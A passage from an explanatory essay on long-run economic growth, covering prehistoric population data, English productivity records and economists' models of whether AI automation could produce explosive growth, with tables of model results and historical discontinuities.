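| Wyoming and Colorado | 13,000 to 6,000 years ago | 0.04% |
| South America | 14,000 to 6,000 years ago | 0 to 0.13% |
| Kuril Islands | 2,500 to 2,000 years ago | 0.2% |
| Big Horn Basin, Wyoming | five periods of growth | 0.16% to 0.31% |

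The first two rates are about the same as the world's average in Kremer's table between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, when farming was spreading. They are hard to reconcile with either account. If foragers grew as fast as early farmers, the jump in growth when farming began may have been much smaller than the one in Hanson's eras. And if a few hundred thousand Australians grew as fast as a world of many millions, size can't have been the main cause of growth. Growth of 0.04 percent a year for 5,000 years multiplies a population by more than seven, but with Kremer's regression coefficient, Australia's population should have grown by less than 1 percent in that time.

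Tallavaara and Jørgensen attribute such growth to the environment. Populations of living hunter-gatherers can grow by 1 to 3 percent a year, fast enough to turn 100 people into billions within 2,000 years, so something must have repeatedly cut their numbers. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Scandinavia from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries show the population rising, then crashing after war and shortages of game. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that, over the long run, the number of foragers can rise only if the land yields more food. *Holocene Demographic Changes and the Emergence of Complex Societies in Prehistoric Australia* likewise attributes the growth there between 9,000 and 6,000 years ago to plentiful resources, but credits new technology with helping to sustain the population later. Australia's population could therefore have grown partly through invention, though with far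 fewer inventors than Kremer's equation requires.

Farming does seem to have brought a distinct burst of population growth. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) checked radiocarbon curves against the share of young people among buried skeletons, which rises when birth rates are high. That share showed no trend among the last foragers. The skeletons indicate that the population grew for about 720 years after farming arrived, then stayed stable for nearly a thousand years. This evidence doesn't depend on how much charcoal people left, so it answers part of Christiano's objection.

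Other regions show a similar sequence. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) used 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean. Population there began to grow about 8,100 years ago, peaked around 7,500 years ago and then declined for a millennium. Sustained growth resumed only about 4,200 years ago.

Research since Garfinkel's essay has added detail without settling the shape of the long trend. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) estimates that regional population growth was mostly below 0.5 percent a year. It finds two booms in Europe between 8,200 and 7,200 years ago, separated by a pause, where coarser studies had found one long rise. It also reports that the cycles coincide with changes in the sun and the climate, which would make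 them the result of outside shocks and not of population size.

*Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) models foragers and farmers as separate populations in Denmark, Japan and Iberia. Apart from small deviations, the model reproduces the radiocarbon curves for both groups in all three places. This fits a mechanism that Christiano had accepted for the start of farming. If the food supply consists of foraged and farmed food, and only the farmed part is increasing, the growth rate of the total rises sharply once farmed food is no longer a small share.

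Roodman called the radiocarbon evidence for distinct accelerations in different regions his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay. This evidence favours a separate agricultural transition over smooth acceleration. But it shows bursts followed by centuries of stagnation, which don't look like Hanson's steady exponential growth either. The pattern is closest to the account Garfinkel finds most likely, in which growth within each era was irregular and stayed below some rough maximum. Christiano points out that a continuous process with large shocks would also produce bursts, and that the supposed turning points come at different dates in different regions. World population is the sum of these regions, so its growth rate could have risen gradually even if growth in every region jumped. Cold Takes allows for some periods of gradual acceleration and others that look like separate eras.

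### Technology and population density before 1500

Kremer's feedback has two links, and each can be tested without a data series for the whole world. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested the link from technology to population by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Places with better land or more advanced technology had denser populations, but they were not significantly richer. Because density might have encouraged invention, Ashraf and Galor used differences in technology that resulted from how early a region took up farming, which depended partly on its wild plants and animals.

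This is the result we would expect in a Malthusian economy, and it supports Kremer's assumption that better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. But it provides no evidence that more people led to faster invention, and it is also consistent with a single industrial transition.

The data also weaken it. According to Long Now's report on Guinnane's criticism, Galor's work relies heavily on McEvedy and Jones. If they estimated higher populations for places whose economies they thought advanced, their book would show technology and density going together whether or not this was true. The finding on income has a similar weakness, since estimates of ancient incomes often start from the assumption that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

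### When productivity growth began in England

English records of wages and population are good enough to follow productivity for centuries before the Industrial Revolution. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870. The main difficulty was the plague, which killed workers and left each survivor with more land, so wages rose without any improvement in technology. With the exponents Kremer often used, halving the population raises income per person by 26 percent at the same level of technology. The paper had to remove this effect to measure changes in productivity.

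| Period | Productivity growth per decade | Approximate rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1250 to 1600 | 0 | 0 |
| 1600 to 1800 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1810 to 1860 | 5% | 0.5% |

The growth rates in *When Did Growth Begin?* have changed between versions of the paper. Marginal Revolution's 2021 piece of the same title quotes a draft with 4 percent per decade from 1600 to 1810, while another draft has 3 percent until 1760 and 6 percent from 1770. All versions date the start of growth to 1600, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, so the political reforms that followed the revolution can't have started the growth.

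Three and a half centuries without progress, followed by two distinct rises, look more like a transition than a gradual acceleration since the first farmers. But Kremer's model also predicts almost no growth before 1600. If land's share is one third, technology should grow a third as fast as world population. Using the population figures in his table, that is about 0.35 percent per decade between 1200 and 1600, which would be hard to detect given the effects of the plague. Between 1600 and 1800 it is 0.8 percent, less than half the English estimate. England sped up more than world population growth can explain, though it may have been catching up with more advanced neighbours for part of that time.

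Bouscasse and colleagues also find that much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution came from land becoming less important in production, not from faster productivity growth. If land's share is a third, doubling the workforce lowers income per person by 21 percent. If the share falls to a tenth, the loss is only 7 percent. Kremer treats this share as constant, but in England it changed during the period his theory has to explain, which supports Garfinkel's view that the rules of growth changed. Pre-industrial wages could also stay above or below subsistence for long periods, so the Malthusian link was looser than in Kremer's simplest model.

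All this concerns one country, which had less than 1 percent of the world's people in 1600. The theory is about everyone whose ideas could reach one another. Far more of these people lived in China and India, but no comparable estimates of productivity exist for either.

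## Could AI restore the feedback? Models and evidence, 2021 to 2026

Arguments that AI could make growth accelerate again start from the modern economy, so they don't depend much on the ancient population figures. Today, richer parents have fewer children, so extra output no longer adds workers. If a company could buy an AI system that does a worker's job, extra output would add workers again, however many children people had. Economists disagree about how much human work such systems could take over, how soon, and how far the tasks left to people would hold back the rest of the economy.

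### Workers that output can buy

Davidson made this argument in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to check a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She had given AI that would raise world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and about an 80 percent chance by 2100. Davidson concluded that economics gave no good reason to dismiss these estimates.

In his account, AI that could replace people in both production and research would restore the old feedback loop, with AI systems in place of the extra people. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. The old loop made growth accelerate, so his default expectation is that the new one would too.

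That expectation depends on his explanation of the past, which Garfinkel disputes. But Davidson found that models designed for the recent period of steady growth also typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very well for labour. He adds that even people who trust none of the models shouldn't rule out another rise in the growth rate, because it has risen before and 120 years of steady growth is a short record. This argument doesn't make a rise more likely in this century than in any other, though.

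Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, quantified the argument and reviewed nine objections to it in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They think the model behind the argument explains history fairly well. For example, it predicts that long-run growth can't be much faster than the fastest population growth, about 3 percent a year. But they would find the argument persuasive even if the model were wrong about history.

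Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and thought stagnation was plausible too. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, though they warn against much confidence in that number. Their estimate already includes the chance that such AI never arrives, so they consider explosive growth considerably more likely than Davidson did.

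### The condition for acceleration

Suppose output depends on technology and on inputs that money can buy:

Y = A × X^c

A is the level of technology, and X is every input that people can increase by spending output on it. The exponent c is the percentage by which output rises when X rises by 1 percent. X excludes land and human workers because spending more doesn't produce more of them.

Technology comes from research. Let ρ be the percentage by which technology eventually rises if research effort permanently rises by 1 percent. In Jones's equation, ρ is ψ / (1 − φ).

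Now suppose output rises by 1 percent, and people continue to spend the same fractions of it on inputs and on research. X rises by 1 percent, which raises output by c percent. If money can buy researchers, research effort also rises by 1 percent, which eventually raises technology, and therefore output, by ρ percent. The original 1 percent has led to a further c + ρ percent. Growth accelerates if each round is larger than the one before, so the condition is

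c + ρ > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in different notation. They take ρ to be 0.32, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy. The table below also assumes that a 1 percent increase in machines raises output by 0.3 percent, in labour by 0.6 percent and in land by 0.1 percent.

| What extra output can buy | c | ρ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
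| Machines and AI researchers | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Machines and AI workers, but no AI researchers | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Machines, AI workers and AI researchers | 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.22 |

The economy of the past century resembles the top row, because researchers' wages rose along with output. In the bottom row, growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. When ρ is 0.32, c needs to be only 0.68.

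In this table, AI that only does research does not make growth accelerate. Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models similarly found that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research might not. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* also argues against the common view that AI will affect the economy mainly through research, a view it attributes to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others.

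This conclusion depends heavily on ρ. If ψ were 3/4 and φ were 1/2, ρ would be 1.5, and AI researchers alone would be enough. Fort and colleagues' results suggest that Bloom and colleagues may have overestimated how fast ideas get harder to find, in which case ρ is above 0.32.

The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the yearly increase in output is proportional to output raised to the power c + ρ. The numbers in the bottom row give a scale exponent B of about 0.2, compared with Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for the past 12,000 years. With B at 0.2, output has to grow 32-fold before its growth rate doubles, and an economy growing at 3 percent would take 150 years to reach 30 percent. The restored feedback could therefore produce explosive growth this century only if AI also raised growth quickly at the start.

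### How fast the number of AI workers could rise

Human populations rarely grow by more than 3 percent a year, but factories can build computers much faster. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore consider an economy in which technology doesn't improve and people invest in both machines and AI workers. If AI workers can do everything people do, and output doesn't depend on land, doubling the machines and the AI workers doubles output. Output then grows at a constant rate, which depends on the share of output people invest and the cost of an AI worker.

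They estimate the cost of an AI worker from the computing power of the human brain. A commonly cited best guess is 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the hardware prices they used in 2023, a machine that fast cost about $15,000. If AI software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, an AI worker would cost about that much. Growth would then exceed 30 percent a year if people invested at least 20 percent of output, a normal investment rate for Western countries.

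In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a tenfold rise in the cost of AI workers, to $150,000 each, would cut growth by a factor of five, to about 6 percent. They also assume that equipment wears out at a rate far below 30 percent a year. If it lost 15 percent of its value annually, growth would fall from 30 percent to about 15 percent. On the other hand, their assumption that hardware never gets cheaper is pessimistic. Hanson had obtained a similar jump in 2001 from a standard growth model, in which output grew by 4.3 percent a year before the widespread use of machine intelligence and by roughly 40 percent afterwards, about as fast as computing capacity was improving.

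Rapid automation could also cause a temporary surge in growth. If AI took over most jobs within a few years and output rose tenfold in eight years, growth would average 33 percent a year, even if it later returned to 3 percent. That would count as explosive growth by the usual definition, but a one-time move to a higher level of output would not show that growth rises with the size of the economy.

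### Feedback between industries

The simple condition treats all research as one activity with one value of ρ. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek instead model research as a network in which progress in one industry makes research in others more productive.

Their model has two kinds of feedback. The technological kind runs between areas of research. For instance, better chips help researchers develop better AI software, which in turn helps them design better chips. In the economic kind, as in Davidson's earlier argument, a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

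An example with made-up numbers shows why the connections matter. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in chips improves software by 0.6 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in software improves chips by 2 percent. A 1 percent improvement in chips then leads to a further 1.2 percent improvement in chips, and the next round is larger again. If software improved by only 0.4 percent for each 1 percent in chips, the rounds would shrink to 0.8 percent, then 0.64 percent, and eventually die out. Money from a growing economy can make up this shortfall by paying for more research in both industries.

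Davidson and his coauthors calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. With AI doing all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, simulated output becomes infinite within six years. In the one-sector arithmetic above, AI would have to do all research and about 63 percent of other work before growth accelerated at all. Unusually high returns to computing research probably explain part of the difference. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply that 1 percent more research eventually makes chips 5 percent better, about fifteen times the return they found for the economy as a whole.

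The six years begin when AI takes over software research completely, so the result is not a forecast for the early 2030s. It also depends on how much improvements in software and chips help the rest of the economy, which nobody has measured well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), a paper on AI systems that improve AI, lists as future work both estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback and measuring the return to research when growth is not steady. Existing estimates of ρ come mostly from a century of steady growth, but the theory requires the value ρ would have if research effort rose tenfold in a few years.

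*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on the same research, attributes the larger economic effects to the use of abundant AI throughout the economy. This requires AI to be good at jobs very different from writing software, and economists who expect slower growth doubt that it will soon do all of them well.

### What happens when half of all tasks are nearly free

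The main objection is that making a product requires many tasks, and those that improve slowly limit overall growth. In a 2019 model, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest form of automation. Growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing goods and ideas, but a few essential tasks that improved slowly could keep growth low even if machines did nearly everything else.

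Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, the tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task makes total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti mostly use a σ of 0.3.

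A σ of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose that 100 workers divide their time equally between office work and physical work, and that output is

2 / (1/C + 1/P)

where C is the amount of office work and P the amount of physical work. With 50 units of each, output is 50. If AI multiplies the amount of office work by ten, output rises to 91. If AI makes office work unlimited, 1/C falls to zero and output rises to 100. Making half of the economy's tasks free has doubled output, and any further improvement in the office AI adds nothing.

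The general formula, for tasks that account for a fraction v of all costs, is

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − v))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive it assuming that nothing else changes, so the 50 office workers do nothing after AI replaces them. If they moved to physical work and did it equally well, P would rise to 100 and output to 200. The table shows both versions for half of all tasks.

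| σ | Output if the other half stays the same | Output if the freed workers do the other half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| 0.5 | 2 times as high | 4 times as high |
| 0.75 | 8 times as high | 16 times as high |

The assumption about freed workers matters nearly as much as σ. Accountants won't all become good electricians, and physical work also needs tools and buildings, so the true effect is probably between the two columns. Over 20 years, a 1.35-fold rise in output would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and a 2.7-fold rise would add about 5 points. The extra growth would end once the tasks were free, unless it also led to faster research or further automation.

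Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so making all of it free would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assume that work that can be done at a computer accounts for a third of output, or half of what goes to labour. Making that work free would raise output by about 19 percent if σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives a gain of 19 percent for replacing half of all inputs, but the formula gives 19 percent for replacing a third and 35 percent for replacing half.

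Computers are the best historical example. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but American income per person still grows by about 2 percent a year. Because computing became so cheap, its share of the economy stayed small. Information technology made up 3 to 4.5 percent of American output from 1985 to 2025, according to slides for a May 2026 talk (Jones 2026).

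### How long bottlenecks could last

How long bottlenecks delay acceleration depends on how fast automation removes them. To estimate how fast it has done so in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks that the American economy had always needed and to judge what share of them machines did in each period. The share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster at their tasks than people did at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth since then.

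Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". If automation has proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimates are too uncertain to be much help in predicting how quickly AI will change growth, though they are consistent with the idea that growth comes from moving work to machines that keep improving.

Jones and Tonetti then used the estimates to simulate the future. In their model, automation produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They measure the strength of this feedback by a number, Φ. As with c + ρ, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The table gives the results of their March 2026 draft for the case in which the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

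| | AI continues the past pattern | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | steady growth of 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

Even in the cautious simulation, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year. But the transition is so slow that income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than with constant growth. The numbers are preliminary. In Jones's slides from May, the fast simulation starts at 4.7 percent instead of 4.2, and its highest labelled growth rate has risen from 9.6 to 13 percent.

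But if people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows. Suppose machines become infinitely good at 95 percent of tasks but can never do the remaining 5 percent. With σ at 0.3, output rises by a factor of about 3.6, and growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year. Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

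Replies to this objection mostly concern the pace of automation. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. The two groups accept similar models of what happens once AI can do everything, but economists usually expect the last essential tasks to take much longer to automate.

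Bayesian Investor also objects that the model has a fixed set of tasks, whereas a real economy can invent new products that avoid its bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti considered adding new tasks, but if every task is essential, an extra one can lower output because it is one more thing that can go wrong. They instead treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers replaced hand tools with an ox and plough and later with a tractor. This works well for farming but is less convincing for consumption, because people can switch their spending from expensive goods that need human labour to cheap ones that don't. The easier it is to switch, the higher σ is for the whole economy.

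Some tasks might stay human only because customers prefer people. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this a weak objection to explosive growth, and think those who raise it may underestimate AI that can flexibly do human work. But customers may prefer people even when AI is more capable. Audiences still pay to watch people play chess, though computers have long been better at it. Such preferences would stop growth from exploding only if people were unwilling to accept more of other goods in place of human services.

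### Land, energy and regulation

AI can't produce more land, and power stations and chips take time to build. In the simple condition, with ρ at 0.32, fixed inputs prevent acceleration only if their share of production is above 32 percent, and land's share today is much lower. But if other inputs can't easily replace land and energy, the share of land and energy will rise as everything else becomes cheap. Growth could therefore accelerate at first and stop accelerating later. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such limits exist, but complain that critics rarely calculate how much growth they would allow. The calculation matters because a cap of 40 percent a year would have very different consequences from a cap of 4 percent.

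They take regulation more seriously. Governments could slow growth by restricting the development of AI or its use in particular jobs. To prevent explosive growth, most countries would have to maintain such restrictions for a long time, although each would gain by relaxing them. As costs fell, more developers could also afford to build AI, which would make the rules harder to enforce. But regulation could delay growth without any global agreement. If the law required a human teacher in every classroom or a human signature on every building plan, those jobs would remain weak links even after AI could do them.

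### What the economy shows so far

Growth has not yet risen as these models predict it would if AI replaced workers. By the IMF's figures, world output is still growing by a little over 3 percent a year and American output by a little over 2 percent. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, American income per person was growing by more than 4 percent a year at the start. That simulation doesn't describe the economy of 2026, though growth could still speed up later.

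Steady growth this year is weak evidence about future growth. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* argues that the lasting effects of language models would take years to appear in data on employment, output or productivity. Earlier technologies also took years or decades, because businesses first had to change how they worked. Jones makes the same point about electricity and computers, which changed the economy over about 50 years.

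Investment in AI is easier to see. Business Standard's October report on the IMF forecast credited it with supporting world growth. But a data centre counts as output in the year it is built, so an investment boom raises growth even if AI has no effect on productivity. The boom shows that people are spending output on AI, which is half of the feedback. It doesn't show the other half, which is that the AI they buy raises output by enough to pay for more of it.

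In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether computing was about to make growth explode. If it were, productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information technology's share of the economy should all be rising. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that an explosion was not near.

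Later figures are similar. In Jones's long series, growth in American income per person has not departed for long from 2 percent a year, and information technology is still a small part of output. Only capital's share of income has changed in the predicted direction. In Jones and Tonetti's data for American private business, it rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. Most of that rise came before companies used language models and so has other causes. Capital's share is also a less informative test than it seems, because in Jones and Tonetti's central simulations growth accelerates while the share stays roughly constant.

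There is much better evidence that AI is useful. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted in February that researchers already use it to make discoveries in fields such as drug development and materials science, and compared its role in research to that of personal computers. But personal computers greatly improved people's ability to invent things for 50 years while growth stayed at about 2 percent, so AI could be useful without speeding up growth. Jones suggests that inventions like electricity and the computer may have kept growth from falling, and that AI could do the same for a while.

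Size would speed up growth again only if a larger economy bought more AI labour and that labour raised the growth rate, not just the level of output. A drug discovered by AI is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that doubling the number of AI systems would double the rate of discovery. The most direct evidence would come from industries where AI does nearly all the research. If progress there sped up as spending on AI rose, with no increase in the number of people, ρ would be high enough to matter. If spending rose tenfold and the rate of progress stayed the same, the pattern would match that of the chip industry since the 1970s.

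Most forecasts by economists are far below explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel that raises this to 0.7 points. In the survey of growth experts that Davidson examined, every respondent saw at least a 90 percent chance that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. The average forecast was 2.1 percent. The respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, and the organisers gave them data only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI.

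Growth data may settle part of this disagreement fairly soon. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, income per person grows by more than 6 percent a year by 2030, compared with little more than 2 percent in the slow one. It will take far longer to tell the slow simulation from no acceleration at all, or to learn whether some tasks will always need people. In the slow simulation, growth over the next 75 years is nearly the same whether machines eventually take over every task or never learn the last few.

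## Would a one-time gain in intelligence fit the trend?

A smaller change than AI taking over most human work might also speed up growth. Suppose AI made research ten times as productive and then stopped improving. This would be a one-time intelligence gain, a single lasting rise in the ability or number of the minds doing research. Whether it would fit the past trend depends on what counts as normal progress, meaning what one would predict by extrapolating that trend. A rise to 30 percent annual growth would be extraordinary if growth normally stays at 3 percent, but if growth normally speeds up as the economy gets larger, the rise would just come earlier than expected.

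### How the baseline changes the size of a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The old trend would have needed 100 years to add 200 units, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years moderate and one of at least a hundred years large.

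The researchers assume that a trend is a straight line or an exponential unless the record is very clearly something else. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, shows how much this choice matters. It seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) finds that it was about 400 years ahead of steady growth in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. *Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) finds eleven moderate jumps in the warships' tonnage and six in their displacement with the usual extrapolation, but none with the hyperbola.

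The hyperbola makes the ship look more ordinary than it was. The curve reached infinity little more than a decade later, so no ship, however large, could have been many more years ahead of it. The curve also stopped fitting soon afterwards, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Close to the date when it reaches infinity, a hyperbolic baseline makes almost any jump look normal, even when the trend is about to end.

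The table applies the same measure to the world economy, supposing that growth rose from 3 to 30 percent in 2030.

| Baseline | When growth would have reached 30% anyway | How early the rise is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant growth of 3% | never | no number of years is enough |
| Hyperbola that starts from 3% in 2030, with B = 0.55 | about 2085 | 55 years |
| Roodman's curve as he first fitted it | about 2043 | 13 years |

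A one-time gain in intelligence would fit Roodman's original curve most easily, because that curve puts growth at about 7 percent in 2020, twice the actual rate. Anyone who uses it as the baseline has to treat the past half-century as a temporary delay.

A tenfold rise is roughly what Cotra considered in her forecast for Open Philanthropy. Most economists expect much less. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes an OECD estimate that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. Even the upper figure would raise growth from 3 to 3.6 percent, about as much as it rises in ten years on the hyperbola in the table's middle row.

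### A tenfold gain in three models

In Solow's growth model, technology improves at a constant rate whatever people do, so greater intelligence can only make each worker more effective. If everybody became able to do twice as much work, output would eventually be twice what it would otherwise have been, and growth would return to 3 percent a year. The gain would equal 23 years of normal growth.

In Jones's semi-endogenous model without duplicated work, technology grows at the rate q × S / A^β, where S is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. With a β of 3, close to the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy, technology improves by 1 percent a year if the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year.

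Making research ten times as productive multiplies q by ten, which immediately raises the growth rate of technology from 1 percent to 10 percent. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas faster, so growth starts to fall at once. It returns to 1 percent when A^β is ten times as high as it would otherwise have been, at which point technology is 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as advanced. With a β of 3.4, the multiple is just under 2. On the AI Impacts measure, technology is 40 years ahead after the first decade and eventually 77 years ahead.

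In the hyperbolic model, the growth rate is s × Y^B. A tenfold rise in research productivity multiplies s by ten, which raises growth from 3 to 30 percent. Growth then keeps rising because output feeds back into research. Output grows as much in the next year as it would have in the next ten, and the divergence date is 6 years away instead of 61. Without the gain, output would have to grow 66-fold (10^(1/0.55)) before growth reached 30 percent.

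| Years after the gain | Technology growth, semi-endogenous model | Level of technology compared with no gain | Output growth, hyperbolic model | Output growth, hyperbolic model without the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 30% | 3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 1.15 | 45% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.31 | 171% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 | – | 3.6% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 | – | 17% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.12 | – | – |

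The dashes mark dates after the equation has diverged, so the hyperbolic column is reliable only as a sign of direction.

The last two models differ on whether extra output leads to more researchers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* identifies this as the condition that separates steady from accelerating growth. Extra output no longer adds people, so the semi-endogenous model is the better guide to a one-time gain today. The gain would permanently raise the growth rate only if something also restored the feedback from output to research.

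### Has growth ever sped up this much?

Tenfold is small beside the changes between Hanson's growth eras, each of which was more than a hundredfold in his preferred model.

Economic growth became ten times as fast during industrialisation, over two centuries in which world output doubled four times. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* uses De Long's estimates to list how long each doubling has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. The doubling that ended in 1765 took 200 years, and the one that ended in 1960 took 20. But the largest change from one doubling to the next was only threefold, from 600 years to 200.

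Christiano has also proposed a test of whether a speed-up is gradual. Before output doubles in one year, it should complete a doubling within four years, and before it doubles in two years, it should complete one within eight. A smooth hyperbola with a B of 0.55 passes easily, because each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test to the whole record of world output and found that the industrial revolution passed and that there were only two apparent failures. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably also failed the test between 10,000 and 4000 BCE.

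A sudden tenfold gain would not fit the trend. At 30 percent growth, output doubles in about two years, so there should already have been a doubling within eight or nine years, but the fastest doubling in Christiano's list took 15. The only precedents by this test would come from when farming began, and they are weak because the population figures for those millennia are little more than guesses.

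Individual technologies provide clearer cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, examines 38 trends. The highest temperature at which any known material is superconducting had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 physicists found a material that superconducts at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, fourteen times as fast. The speed record for aircraft rose by 16 miles per hour each year before a 1956 flight and by 129 afterwards. Printing had a smaller effect on the number of books in western Europe, which doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years afterwards.

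Across 38 trends, AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress. Ten events produced a jump of over a century's worth that also departed clearly from a well-established trend. These numbers overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain them. World output combines thousands of technologies, so a jump in one hardly affects the total. A gain in research ability could affect the total more, because it might speed up many technologies at once.

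Some of the jumps came from thresholds. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane was about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When their range reached 1,600 miles in 1919, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Research could have a similar threshold if AI that does most of a project still has to wait for people to do the rest. But the investigation also included two AI cases, the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and the 2012 success of AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images. Neither showed a jump of even ten years' progress, though AlexNet had only two years of earlier results to compare with.

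### Did bigger brains speed up growth?

Human evolution is the only known case of minds becoming capable of science and engineering. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans have farms, cities and spacecraft. If a modest gain in intelligence had such large effects, a gain from AI might too.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds this argument weak for two reasons. First, evolution favoured animals that survived and got on with each other, not animals that were good at engineering. Chimpanzees may be poor engineers because they were never selected for it, in which case the technological gap between them and humans is weak evidence of how much the brain had to improve to produce it. Second, humans may owe much of their success to language,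 which lets a whole population use what one person has learned. In that case, the big change was in the intelligence of groups rather than individuals.

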